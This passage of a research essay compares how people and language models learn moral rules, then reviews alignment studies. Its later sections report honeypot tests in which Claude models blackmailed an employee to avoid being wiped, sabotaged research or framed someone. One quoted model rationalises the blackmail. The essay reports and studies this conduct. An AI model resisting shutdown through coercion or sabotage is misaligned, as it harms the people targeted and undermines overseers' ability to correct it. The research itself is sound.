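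Legal philosophers have long used the example "no vehicles in the park" to discuss the gap between a rule's text and its purpose. Awad and colleagues point out that a literal reading bans ambulances but may allow drones, which can disturb the park as much as a car. In a 2020 study by Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida, participants judged cases in which a rule's text and purpose conflicted. Both affected whether participants thought someone had broken the rule, but the text had the larger effect. Purpose had more influence on spontaneous judgments, and analytic thinking led people to follow the text more closely.

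This seems to conflict with Awad and colleagues' account, in which people follow rules quickly and automatically but need slower thought to make exceptions. The conflict may arise because the studies asked different questions. Someone who says that an ambulance driver broke the rule but was right to do so has used the rule's text to judge whether it was broken and its purpose to judge whether the driver acted rightly.

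Following a rule's text can also serve a purpose. Levine and colleagues note that rules save people the effort of judging every case, make behaviour easier to predict, and make cheats easier to catch. A participant who tells Hank to refuse may think that neighbours are better off if nobody makes such exceptions. A strict verdict is therefore weak evidence that someone has learned only a surface rule.

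Strict participants may also doubt that the neighbour would agree. Levine and colleagues suggest telling them that he would be happy with suitable compensation but is out of town and cannot consent. Those who doubted he would agree should then become more willing to accept the offer, while those who care about the rule itself should still refuse.

### Learning a rule that has no purpose

People readily learn moral rules without being given a reason for them. In the scenario used in *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* (2025), kidnappers held two groups of hostages and let the participant save one. Each group appeared as the face of a die, with small figures of people inside the dots. Both groups always had the same number of people, but one was spread over more dots. Feedback taught some participants to save the group with more dots and others to save the group with fewer. After 30 training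 trials, participants continued to follow the rule they had learned in 20 new choices without feedback.

A second experiment used the same training, but in each new choice one group had more people than the other. The table shows the results when the group with more people had fewer dots.

| Training | Choices that saved more people |
|---|---|
| Feedback favoured fewer dots | 96% |
| No feedback | 89% |
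| Feedback favoured more dots | 66% |

The paper emphasizes that people dropped the rule they had learned when following it would mean losing lives. But thirty trials of arbitrary feedback also made participants much less likely to follow the familiar principle of saving the greater number than people who had received no feedback. Among those who had learned to choose more dots, the ones who followed the rule most consistently in training later saved the larger group least often.

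Participants who switched may have kept the dot rule for ties. The groups were always the same size in training, so the feedback also fitted "save more people, and if the numbers are equal, choose more dots". If so, they used what they already knew about morality to decide where the new rule applied. They may also have treated the dots as a guessing game, since nothing connected the dots with anyone's welfare. The new choices used the same dilemma and the same kind of picture, so the experiments do not show whether anyone would apply the rule in a different situation.

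### Consistency, framing and order

People can also extend their judgments to new cases without first finding a principle. The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar call one way of doing this "consistency reasoning." Someone notices that she judges two similar cases differently and looks for a morally relevant difference between them. If she finds none, she feels pressure to change one of her judgments. In May's account of changing attitudes, parents with gay children were in this position.

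May argues that this kind of change looks very different from statistical rule learning, and that these parents were not just correcting a sampling error. They may have learned nothing new about how other people judge same-sex relationships. The change also differs from the internal alignment that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues modelled, because the parents only had to compare two cases, without adjusting any general principles.

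Consistency alone does not determine which of the two judgments people should change. May suggests that other people influence such decisions, because we take reasons more seriously when those reasons have changed the minds of people we know and trust.

People can judge the same case differently depending on how a researcher describes it, which makes consistency reasoning less reliable. In a 1981 study by Tversky and Kahneman, participants chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the researchers described the outcomes as lives saved, 72% preferred to save 200 people for certain over a one-third chance of saving everyone. When they described the same outcomes as deaths, 78% preferred the gamble. *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* cites evidence of other influences, including how realistic a dilemma is and how accessible the information about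 its consequences is. In economic games, people also tend to choose options that the experimenter has framed as moral.

The order in which people consider cases also affects their judgments. In a 2012 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, order affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's, and it influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. People therefore sometimes adjust their principles to fit judgments they have just made. Consistency reasoning may contribute, because someone who has condemned one act may feel bound to condemn the next one like it.

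Changing the order does not always have such an effect. In the line-cutting study, Awad and colleagues asked half the participants to rate the consequences before judging the cases and the other half to rate them afterwards. They found no difference in the verdicts on any of the 25 scenarios. People may have firmer views about everyday cases of line-cutting than about philosophers' unusual dilemmas.

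### How far people abstract

In these experiments, many people can see what a particular rule is for and use that purpose to judge a case that nobody has explained to them. There is much less evidence that people apply one general principle in every situation. The same person may ask what would happen if everyone fished a certain way, imagine a bargain about a neighbour's house, and follow the letter of the law in a park. Researchers do not yet know how people choose between these methods, or whether each person's preference is stable.

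Human performance is therefore a lower standard for machines than ideal reasoning. A language model that always accepted John's hook, however many others were interested, would match 55% of the adults who took the test. One that changed its answer at the threshold would resemble at most the 27% whose answers varied. A model that answered at random, but accepted the hook as often as people did overall, could match the average for a single version of the story without reasoning like any of the participants. Researchers therefore need to compare patterns of answers across cases.

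When an irrelevant change in wording alters a model's verdict, we also need to know how much the same change affects people before treating the model's failure as unusual. A developer may still want a model to be more consistent than people are.

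## What language models learn from text and from labelled moral verdicts

Bayesian models show how people could infer a rule from a few condemned acts. Language models also learn from examples, but by a different method and from different evidence.

### Two ways of learning from examples

A Bayesian learner has a list of candidate rules and a probability for each. A neural network has no such list. It has a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and each setting of the weights gives one way of responding to every possible input. Training repeatedly replaces the current setting, θ, with a slightly better one:

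θ_new = θ − η × ∇L(θ)

The loss, L, measures how badly the network predicts the training examples. ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the step size. In pretraining, the loss is the sum of −log P(next word | words so far) over the text. In training on labelled moral verdicts, it is usually the sum of −log P(verdict | case).

These two losses use the same evidence differently. Predicting text builds in something like the size principle. In the littering example, only a tenth of the violations of the consequence-based rule involve dropping a wrapper. A network that predicts complaints using that rule therefore gives a complaint about dropping a wrapper a tenth of the probability it would have under the act-based rule. This raises its loss by log 10, or about 2.3, for each such complaint. After three complaints the difference is 6.9, which matches the 1,000 to 1 preference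 for the act-based rule that the size principle gives.

This effect disappears with labelled verdicts. Dropping a wrapper is wrong under both rules, so both predict the three labels with zero loss, and would still do so after a thousand more examples of dropped wrappers. To learn the narrower rule from the labels, the network needs an example, labelled "acceptable", of someone walking past litter.

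*The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition* (2010) describes this as the difference between generative and discriminative learning. A generative learner models how its examples came about and assumes they are a sample of what it is learning. It can therefore learn from positive examples alone, because the absence of a pattern is also evidence. A discriminative learner only maps cases to labels, like the islander who hears the inspector's verdicts on people stopped at random.

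| | Bayesian learner | Network in pretraining | Network trained on verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | A list of rules with probabilities | One setting of the weights at a time | One setting of the weights at a time |
| Prior | Probabilities set in advance | The network's design, starting weights and training method | Mainly the pretrained weights |
| Sampling assumption | Strong or weak, as the modeller chooses | The text is a sample of what to predict | None about how the cases were chosen |
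| Evidence that a rule is too wide | Under strong sampling, expected violations that never appear | Expected text that never appears | Cases labelled "acceptable" |

Pretrained weights act only loosely as a prior. Fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly, which favours generalizations the network can already represent. But nobody can read each rule's probability from the weights, so it is hard to predict which of two rules a network will adopt when both fit the labels.

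### A child's evidence and a model's evidence

*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how many words children hear by the age of five, which range from 6 million to 60 million. Most language models are trained on billions. A model trained on 3 billion words has had 100 times as much input as a child who has heard 30 million.

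Language models also learn from a different kind of evidence than children do. A toddler who bites his mother hears "no", sees her face and knows what he has just done. A model learns from advice columns, novels and court judgments, in which adults often describe an act and explain what was wrong with it. This text also includes the views of many communities, whereas a young child mostly hears from one. A model may therefore learn a moral distinction from explanations that parents wouldn't give a three-year-old, so its success is weak evidence about whether a child could learn the distinction from examples.

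### What pretraining already supplies

Models can predict conventional norms very accurately. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 settings to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. Each of 555 Americans had rated how appropriate 50 of the scenarios were, on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating of each scenario. Its estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, which was closer to the averages than any participant's own ratings. When the researchers rounded three later models' estimates to whole numbers, as participants had to do with their ratings, the models were still more accurate than 96% to 99% of participants.

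This comparison favours the models, because the participants were not trying to predict the average. Someone who knows that most people disapprove of singing on a bus, but doesn't mind it herself, may give a high rating and count as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues argue, however, that such ratings largely estimate a shared standard, and suggest checking this by asking people to predict the average.

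The models tended to misjudge the same scenarios in the same direction, with correlations between their errors of 0.29 to 0.60. People rated mumbling at the movies 4 on average, while every model rated it below 2. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the models applied the usual negative associations of "mumbling" and missed that it is the most considerate way to speak in a cinema. If so, the models had learned a surface regularity about a word and failed to apply the reason for being quiet. This explanation is a guess about a handful of scenarios, but researchers could test it by varying whether speaking quietly spares anyone a disturbance.

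These were all released chat models, so fine-tuning may have contributed to their accuracy. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, studied four base models, which have had pretraining only. They used a method called Internal Coherence Maximization, which searches for a set of labels that the model itself finds coherent:

1. Give a few cases random labels, "true" or "false".
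2. Propose a label for another case, or a new label for an old one, and repair any contradictions, such as "A is better than B" together with "B is better than A".
3. Keep the change if it improves the overall score, and occasionally keep it even if it does not, so that the search does not get stuck.

The search uses no human verdicts. The score is high when the model can predict each label from the case and all the other labels, and it falls with each contradiction.

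On everyday moral claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", the resulting labels agreed with human ones at least 81% of the time for all four models. When the researchers asked the smallest Llama model for its verdicts directly, it did barely better than chance. On a second set of commonsense cases, the search raised that model's accuracy from 65% to 86%, and that of a similar-sized Mistral model from 67% to 96%. The gains were smaller on a task labelled "utilitarianism", where the same two models reached only 60%. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of weighing consequences for different people. But their sample item is about which of two afternoons with a younger brother was more pleasant, so some of the difficulty may come from options that are almost equally pleasant.

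The search shows that a model has much of what it needs to reproduce these verdicts before any developer trains it on them, but not that it has the principles behind them. Labels can predict one another because they share a reason, or because certain words usually accompany bad conduct. The human verdicts had also been public for years, so some may have been in the pretraining text.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* looks inside the network instead. It uses moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. As a model reads, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, h, called its activity. For each foundation the researchers computed

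v = average h for scenarios about that foundation − average h for contrasting scenarios

and scaled v to length 1. They then gave the model Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, and multiplied each post's activity by v to get a score. In all seven base models, posts about a given foundation tended to score higher on its direction than other posts. Fine-tuning strengthened some of these directions and weakened others, but did not create them.

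Some of the separations were small. In the weakest cases, a post about the foundation would score higher than another post only a little more than 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers also reported the layer with the clearest separation for each model and foundation, which makes the results look stronger. A direction for "authority" might partly reflect words associated with parents, bosses and police.

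The researchers therefore added the directions to the models' activity while the models answered a moral questionnaire. Across 14 base and fine-tuned models, this shifted answers about the chosen foundation steadily up or down in 68 of 70 tests. So the directions affect what models say about moral concerns. The questionnaire does not test whether they help a model judge a case in which the vocabulary of authority is present but the reason for respecting it is absent, or vice versa.

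### What labelled verdicts add

Early attempts to teach models morality relied on labels. The ETHICS dataset, which Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, contains more than 130,000 scenarios on justice, duty, virtue, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. English-speaking workers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote and checked the scenarios. The researchers discarded ambiguous ones and added altered versions of some others to weaken misleading cues. Pairing a scenario with its altered version helps a discriminative learner if a small change reverses the verdict, because the pair shows where a rule stops applying. Delphi followed in 2021 with the much larger Commonsense Norm Bank, which included commonsense cases from ETHICS.

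Human labels seem to add less to a pretrained model than these projects assumed. Alizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned models on human labels or on the models' own coherent labels. On the Norm Bank sample, the models' own labels worked slightly better for three of the four models. On most ETHICS tasks, they worked as well as human labels. For these simple verdicts, models may already be able to distinguish most of the cases, and learn from human labels mainly which question to answer and in what form.

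Other labels are harder to learn. In *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, to classify texts by the moral foundation at stake. The 7,500 examples were either descriptions of situations or one-sentence rules of thumb, such as "If you crash into someone's car, you should pay for their repairs." For comparison, they also trained BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

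Accuracy on the rules of thumb used for training approached 100% within several passes through the data, but accuracy on examples held out of training from the same datasets stayed far lower. The film reviews produced no comparable gap. The researchers then reduced each task to two categories and added more training data. Held-out accuracy climbed towards 100% on film reviews, but it rose only slightly on one moral dataset and not at all on the other.

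Liu and colleagues call their explanation the "pragmatic dilemma". Language models learn what words mean largely from the words that appear around them, so they represent texts with similar wording in similar ways. Unlike positive reviews, moral situations that involve the same concern are often worded differently. For example, one dataset labels both "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed" as subversion of authority. A model that relies on similar wording will get a new case right only if it has trained on one much like it.

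To test this on larger models, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B to give moral judgments. They compared each test case with a random selection of training cases and scored each pair as

S = cos(h_train, h_test) × P(judgment_train | case_train)

The first term measures how similar the model's activity is for the two cases, and the second measures how well the model has learned the training case. In at least 97% of the test cases, the model was more likely to repeat the judgments of higher-scoring training cases than those of lower-scoring ones.

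But this would also happen in a model that had learned the principle. Such a model should represent two cases of betrayal similarly because both are betrayals, and then judge them alike. To test whether the models' similarities followed wording or moral reasons, Liu and colleagues checked how often the ten highest-scoring training cases shared the test case's moral foundation. They concluded that the models were still relying on semantic similarity. Their comparison with film reviews weakens this conclusion. Models generalize well on film reviews, even though only about half of the ten highest-scoring cases shared the test review's label, which is what chance would give with two labels. A poor match among the highest-scoring cases is therefore not good evidence of poor generalization.

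Ambiguous labels could also explain the gap between training and held-out accuracy. If annotators could reasonably have filed the birthday party under care or fairness, the network could memorize their choice without being able to predict what they would choose in a new case. A large network can memorize even random labels, so the near-perfect training accuracy is weak support for Liu and colleagues' inference that the task was not too difficult. Testing this explanation would require measuring how often new annotators agree with the labels, since no learner can be expected to do much better than that on held-out cases.

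In a follow-up, *Pragmatic Inference for Improving Social Reasoning Generalization in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to label a chatbot's reply "agree", "neutral" or "disagree", using only examples on which the annotators were unanimous. Training on the verdicts alone gave accuracies between 15% and 50%, and five of the nine results were below the 33% expected from guessing. Results that low suggest a problem with the training or the answer format, since a model that had learned nothing could do better by always giving the most common label. Training on the reasoning that connects the case to the verdict raised accuracy to between 69% and 77%.

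These results make it plausible that verdict labels alone teach moral categories poorly, but they are weak evidence about why. The held-out cases also came from the same sources as the training cases, so even a model with no gap would not have shown that it could judge out-of-distribution cases.

### Rule-learning tasks given to models

No published study appears to have given language models the moral rule-learning tasks that Nichols and his colleagues used with people. The closest work on the size principle uses the number game, in which a hidden rule produces numbers from 1 to 100 and the player judges which other numbers fit. The examples 2, 16 and 4 fit both "powers of two", which has 7 members in that range, and "even numbers", which has 50. The size principle therefore favours powers of two by (50/7)^3, or about 364 to 1.

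*On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on this game. When asked the question directly, the models mostly failed to narrow their guesses as they saw more examples. Llama-3-8B said "yes" to 85% of the numbers, compared with 24% for people. When the prompt also listed each number's properties, for example that 64 is even, a perfect square and a power of two, OpenAI's GPT-4o behaved much like people. It could already identify almost all of these properties when asked, so it had probably failed earlier because it didn't consider the candidate rules.

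Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, found the opposite mistake in o1-mini, another OpenAI model. Given only the number 15, people guessed that nearby numbers or other multiples of 5 might also fit. o1-mini mostly accepted only 15, which is close to the failure to generalize that Xu and Tenenbaum had warned of. Given four examples, its answers were about as close to a Bayesian model's as people's were. Overall, its answers best fitted a learner that has no prior and always picks the smallest rule consistent with the examples.

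These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Pretraining rewards something similar to the size principle, but the results are a reason not to assume that a model will therefore apply the principle to examples in its prompt.

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test with social rules. A small model joined two other models that were discussing difficult exam questions. Those two followed an arbitrary norm, such as including a certain symbol in every message, and answered "No response." to any message that broke it. The newcomer could use their help, but nobody told it the norm. The researchers wrote 48 norms that the models were unlikely to have met in training.

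The newcomer could not reliably learn the norm from a record of the last ten discussions, even when the newcomer was a leading model. It did much better with an added component that inferred the norm and edited its messages. The researchers then gave the other two models personal habits that nobody enforced, and the newcomers copied these too. In one case the norm required only a single symbol, but the component concluded that every message needed that symbol, a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish".

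A cautious newcomer has some reason to copy everything, since adding a word is easy and being excluded is a serious harm. So Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and introduced habits that took up many of those words, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Copying these habits used up the space the newcomer needed for its answer. In most versions of the test, both accuracy and compliance with the norm fell steeply. They contrast this with a 2016 study by Keupp and colleagues, in which preschoolers copied fewer pointless actions when copying had a drawback.

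This is good evidence that the models had trouble telling an enforced rule from a coincidence. But an arbitrary norm has no underlying principle, so the experiment cannot show whether models would do better with a rule whose purpose they could work out.

### How to run the moral version

The island experiment could easily be adapted for language models. A prompt could describe the island with the small group, list the four violations, and ask about a creature from the other group. Researchers can read the probability of "yes" from many models, and could compare it with the adults' answers and the Bayesian model's. Changing the groups' sizes would test the size principle. If a language model takes account of how the examples were chosen, telling it that an inspector visited only one group should make it more willing to apply the rule to everyone. The creatures and clothes would have to be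 new, since models may have read about Glerks and Hibbles.

In a second experiment, researchers could teach a model a made-up rule with examples of people causing an outcome, then ask about someone who let the outcome happen. Some prompts would first present three consequence-based rules. After those prompts, a model that forms overhypotheses should apply the new rule to omissions more readily, as people did. As in the number game, half the prompts could list the candidate rules, to separate a failure to generate the right rule from a failure to weigh it.

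Researchers should also test learning that changes a model's weights. They could fine-tune copies of one base model on the same violations, giving some copies labelled cases and others ordinary passages in which people complain about the violations. If the loss covers the whole passage, the complaints should produce narrower rules than the labels. A difference between the copies would show how much the format of moral training matters when the content stays the same.

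The test that May suggested for Nichols's account needs a model that learns moral rules under the conditions children face, so none of this work would qualify. Yang and colleagues have built something similar for grammar. They trained networks on 10, 30 or 50 million words, about three quarters of them from transcribed speech, and tested them on grammatical rules for which children hear almost no direct examples. The networks did better than chance after 10 million words, but improved less efficiently than children with more text.

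Researchers could run a moral version by removing complaints about omissions from some of the training text and testing whether the network then treats rules as act-based. A failure would count against Nichols only if the same network could make comparable inferences about other subjects, since otherwise it might just be a poor learner. The transcripts would also need notes on what was happening, because a network that reads "no!" without a description of the bite has much less evidence than the child had.

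## What changes when training includes the reasons

Liu and colleagues found that small models predicted moral judgments far better when trained on the reasoning behind the verdicts than on the verdicts alone, but their test cases resembled the training cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with Anthropic's much larger Claude models, using some training data that looked nothing like the test.

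The study followed Anthropic's 2025 publication of fictional scenarios in which models from many developers sometimes did serious wrong to reach a goal. In one, a model that handles a company's email learns that an employee, Kyle, is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the same research, reports that Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. A staged scenario like this, which offers a model a tempting but wrong way to reach its goal, is called a honeypot evaluation.

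Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 with three honeypots, scenarios that tempted it to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. On average, it did so 22% of the time. The researchers concluded that Anthropic's safety training had left a gap, because nearly all of it consisted of chat conversations, with no examples of a model acting through tools such as email. They think the model therefore fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story.

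### Refusals with and without reasons

The researchers first tried training on scenarios much like the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of them, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts, or roughly 30 million tokens (words and fragments of words), in which the model had not taken the unethical option. The rate of misaligned choices fell only from 22% to 15%.

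The researchers next changed how they generated the responses. They added an instruction to the system prompt, the text a developer gives a model before a conversation starts, and removed the instruction before training. The most effective instruction described an AI that thinks carefully about its role, admits uncertainty, opposes deception, argues openly against unjust rules and leaves final decisions to humans. The resulting responses more often discussed the ethics of the situation, and training on them cut the rate to about 3%. Some of the datasets differed in size, but the results were similar when the researchers repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset.

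The loss function suggests why reasons could help. If a response gives a reason r and then an action a, the model's loss on it is

L = −log P(r | case) − log P(a | case, r)

For a bare refusal, the loss is −log P(a | case), and many rules predict the refusal equally well, including "do not coerce people", "ignore gossip in emails" and "stick to the assigned task". A response might also explain that using Kyle's private life against him would be coercion. If that explanation is ten times as probable under the coercion rule as under the gossip rule, each such response favours the coercion rule over the gossip rule by 10 to 1, just as each complaint about a dropped wrapper favoured the act-based rule.

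However, the formula does not make the action depend on the reason. A model could reduce both terms by learning to write ethical prose and, separately, to turn down temptations.

The plain refusals also contained some reasons. In one that the researchers quote, an AI that inspects damaged fishing boats declines to sabotage a rival system because this would compromise its integrity, but most of the response is about boat safety and the AI's own goals. In a quoted response from the improved set, an AI considers falsifying performance data, discusses deception and the rules it works under, and decides to object openly to an unfair comparison. The experiment therefore compared less ethical reasoning with more, and refusals with no reasons might have done worse than 15%.

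### Advice to people facing dilemmas

A good score after training on near-copies of a test says little about other situations. The researchers therefore built a "difficult advice" dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. They made the dataset in six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution into smaller sections.
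2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Have Claude draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude review the prompt and improve it.
5. Generate a response, with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude read the whole transcript alongside the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrite the response to fit it as closely as possible.

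In one example, a security architect for a power grid says attackers are exploiting the time it takes staff to approve defensive measures. He asks how much of the network an automated system should be allowed to affect without approval. Claude declines to name a figure and asks why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers. It suggests automating measures that are easy to reverse and keeping human approval for those that could seriously disrupt service.

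| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Refusals in near-copies of the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without step 4 | – | 2% |
| Difficult advice without step 6 | – | 19% |

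The advice dataset matched the larger set of refusals with about 1/28 as many tokens. The difference in the number of examples is probably smaller, because the refusal transcripts averaged about 3,000 tokens and the power-grid conversation has just over 1,000. If that conversation is typical, the advice dataset had about a tenth as many examples.

The advice-trained model also did best on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour than the honeypots. Training on near-copies of the honeypots did not improve the audit results. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

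Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence of generalization because it is the only other released model that Anthropic trained on near-copies of the test. Later models' pretraining data may also have included descriptions of the test, since Anthropic had published it by then. The experiments with Sonnet 4 avoid this problem because its pretraining ended before the test was published.

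*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that most alignment techniques focus on plain language models, and that good behaviour learned this way is unlikely to carry over once a model has tools and can act. The failures of Claude 4 support this concern. But in the advice experiment, the model practised giving advice in conversation and then behaved better when it had to act, which is good evidence that such transfer is possible.

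The advice was nevertheless closer to the test in content than in form. The researchers' pipeline began with a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action to advance the model's own interests. Claude then picked out principles in the constitution that seemed relevant. The power-grid conversation is about whether an automated system should act without human approval, which is close to what an AI facing a wipe has to decide. The experiment therefore shows transfer from advice to action on a related theme, but not that advice about, for example, loyalty between friends would have had the same effect.

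### Documents and stories

The researchers also tried synthetic document training, in which a model learns from machine-written texts that resemble pretraining documents. To make these texts, Claude proposed about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, divided each type into subtypes, and drafted several documents for each subtype. It then revised the drafts against the constitution and scored them. Claude was instructed to include some critical and neutral texts as well as favourable ones.

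Documents discussing the constitution taught models its contents better than question-and-answer conversations with the same information. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models get most of their knowledge from documents and learn from conversations mainly how to use it. Training on conversations about unfamiliar facts might even teach a model that the assistant makes things up.

Other documents were stories about AIs that behave well. About 12,000 of them, or 30 million tokens, described a character's thoughts and feelings as well as its actions, so they could show why it acted that way. Many were about ordinary but difficult conversations, and none were specifically about blackmail. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced misalignment by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. With a large collection of constitution documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. These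 rates are not comparable with the 22% for Sonnet 4, because they come from a single honeypot and from models that had received only generic chat training after the documents.

A model could memorize the constitution without acting on it. But the experimental models whose answers to open-ended questions about their values better matched the constitution also tended to blackmail less. The researchers infer that the models had partly internalized the constitution. Models trained on more documents could have improved on both measures for separate reasons, however, which weakens this evidence.

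The improvement also lasted through reinforcement learning, the reward-based form of fine-tuning. The researchers took four versions of a smaller Claude model, one with only generic training and three that had also trained on constitution documents, and rewarded all four for harmless behaviour. The versions that started out better aligned stayed ahead. This was a fairly easy test, because the rewards encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would protect a model whose rewards encourage cheating.

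The models answered "what does Claude think?" differently from "what do you think?", and the gap remained even in Opus 4.5. This suggests that they had learned about Claude's values without fully adopting them. The learner that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues modelled could also infer other people's values without sharing them, and needed a separate process to set its own values.

### Did the models learn the principle?

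Kutasov and colleagues hypothesize that the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. The advice contained no decisions like those in the honeypots, so the model could not have learned a rule such as "do not send threatening emails" from it. The trained model's explanation in one blackmail test also supports the hypothesis. It rejects both threatening Kyle and telling his bosses about the affair, because either would use private information as a weapon. But this is a single transcript that the researchers chose to publish, and other explanations fit the results too.

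The first is that the responses were simply better. The final rewrite in step 6 made the largest difference, cutting misaligned choices from 19% to about 1%. But a rewrite can change a response's tone, length and recommendations as well as its reasons. The researchers did not test equally polished responses that gave no reasons or irrelevant ones. Selecting honeypot responses with a preference model, which is trained to score responses as people would, worked even less well than removing the bad choices. General quality may therefore not be enough, although the researchers think this preference model was poor at scoring responses to such situations.

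Better reasoning could also help without teaching the model anything new about ethics. GPT-4o played the number game much better when the prompt listed each number's properties, most of which it already knew. Ethical training might similarly prompt a model to consider things it already knows. This can't fully explain the improvement, because models without the training often noticed the ethical problem. In one quoted example, a model admits that using the affair could count as blackmail and calls this an ethical grey area, but decides to do it anyway because the stakes are high. Training seems to have changed how much weight models gave to such considerations.

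Much of the improvement could also come from a simpler rule, which is to stay within established procedures and leave important decisions to the people in charge. The most effective instruction for generating refusals was almost identical to this rule, and the power-grid advice follows it. An AI that follows this rule will not blackmail Kyle, whether or not it cares about him. A test could separate the rule from concern for the people affected by having the company's leadership approve a plan to frame an innocent employee. A model that only defers would go along with the plan, while one concerned about the wrong done to the employee would refuse to take part.

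Diversity may also help explain why the advice needed so few examples. In a separate experiment, the researchers added descriptions of tools and more varied system prompts to their reward-based training. Performance on the honeypots improved somewhat faster, even though the users' requests stayed the same and the tools were never useful for answering them. Diversity cannot easily explain the effect of step 6, because the version without the rewrite had the same users with the same problems.

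### Expectations about how AIs behave

The hardest explanation to rule out is that training changed how the model expects AI characters to behave. A model may have learned from science fiction in its pretraining data that an AI threatened with shutdown usually fights back. New training could replace this with an expectation that Claude behaves well. In one of the research-sabotage tests, Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably less often when the scenario called the AI "Claude" than when it used another name. Its good conduct was therefore partly tied to a particular character, or persona.

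In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such expectations by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They added synthetic documents about AIs facing high-stakes decisions to some models' training text, making up about 1% of it. They then gave each model two sets of questions that asked it to choose between a good and a bad action as an AI assistant. The documents covered the situations in only one of the sets.

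| Pretraining text | Bad choices, situations covered | Bad choices, situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Training a model on text about other AIs can strongly affect its choices, even in situations the added documents did not cover. The difference persisted after identical fine-tuning. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

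However, the documents also explained why the AI had rejected the bad option, so this experiment does not separate the effect of expectations from the effect of reasons either. Both sets of questions came from writing about AI safety, and the models only had to pick one of two answers. The added documents made little difference to broad personality traits such as agreeableness, which suggests that the effect was fairly narrow.

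The two studies got different results with fiction. Tice and colleagues found that stories about kind and loyal AIs, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion, were much less effective than documents about specific high-stakes choices. They suggest that plot and scenery take up most of a story, or that generalizing from everyday kindness to serious dilemmas was too hard for such small models. The stories in the Anthropic study may have worked better because the models were more capable, or because the narration explained the characters' reasons. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not know what the stories need to contain, and that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

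An experiment could test whether training improves a model's conduct by teaching it reasons or by changing its expectations about how AIs behave. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents that describe AIs behaving well without explaining why, and another on documents that use only human characters to explain why coercion and sabotage are wrong. The first copy's conduct should improve more if expectations about AIs matter more, and the second's if reasons do. Repeating the test with changed names after the advice training would also help, because the good conduct of a model that had learned why blackmail is wrong should depend less on the name "Claude".

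Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot fully explain several of their results. Their tests cover a limited set of failures, so a perfect score does not rule out harmful actions elsewhere. They worked mainly with small and medium-sized Claude models and do not know whether the methods will keep working as models become more capable. Developers with different base models and training systems might also get different results.

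### Specific rules and general principles

Developers who put principles into training also have to decide how general to make them. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Anthropic, compared two sets of principles. One set targeted five traits, including stated desires for power and self-preservation. The other contained differently worded questions about which response was best for humanity. In both cases, a model used the principles to choose the better response in each pair, and the researchers trained a preference model on its choices.

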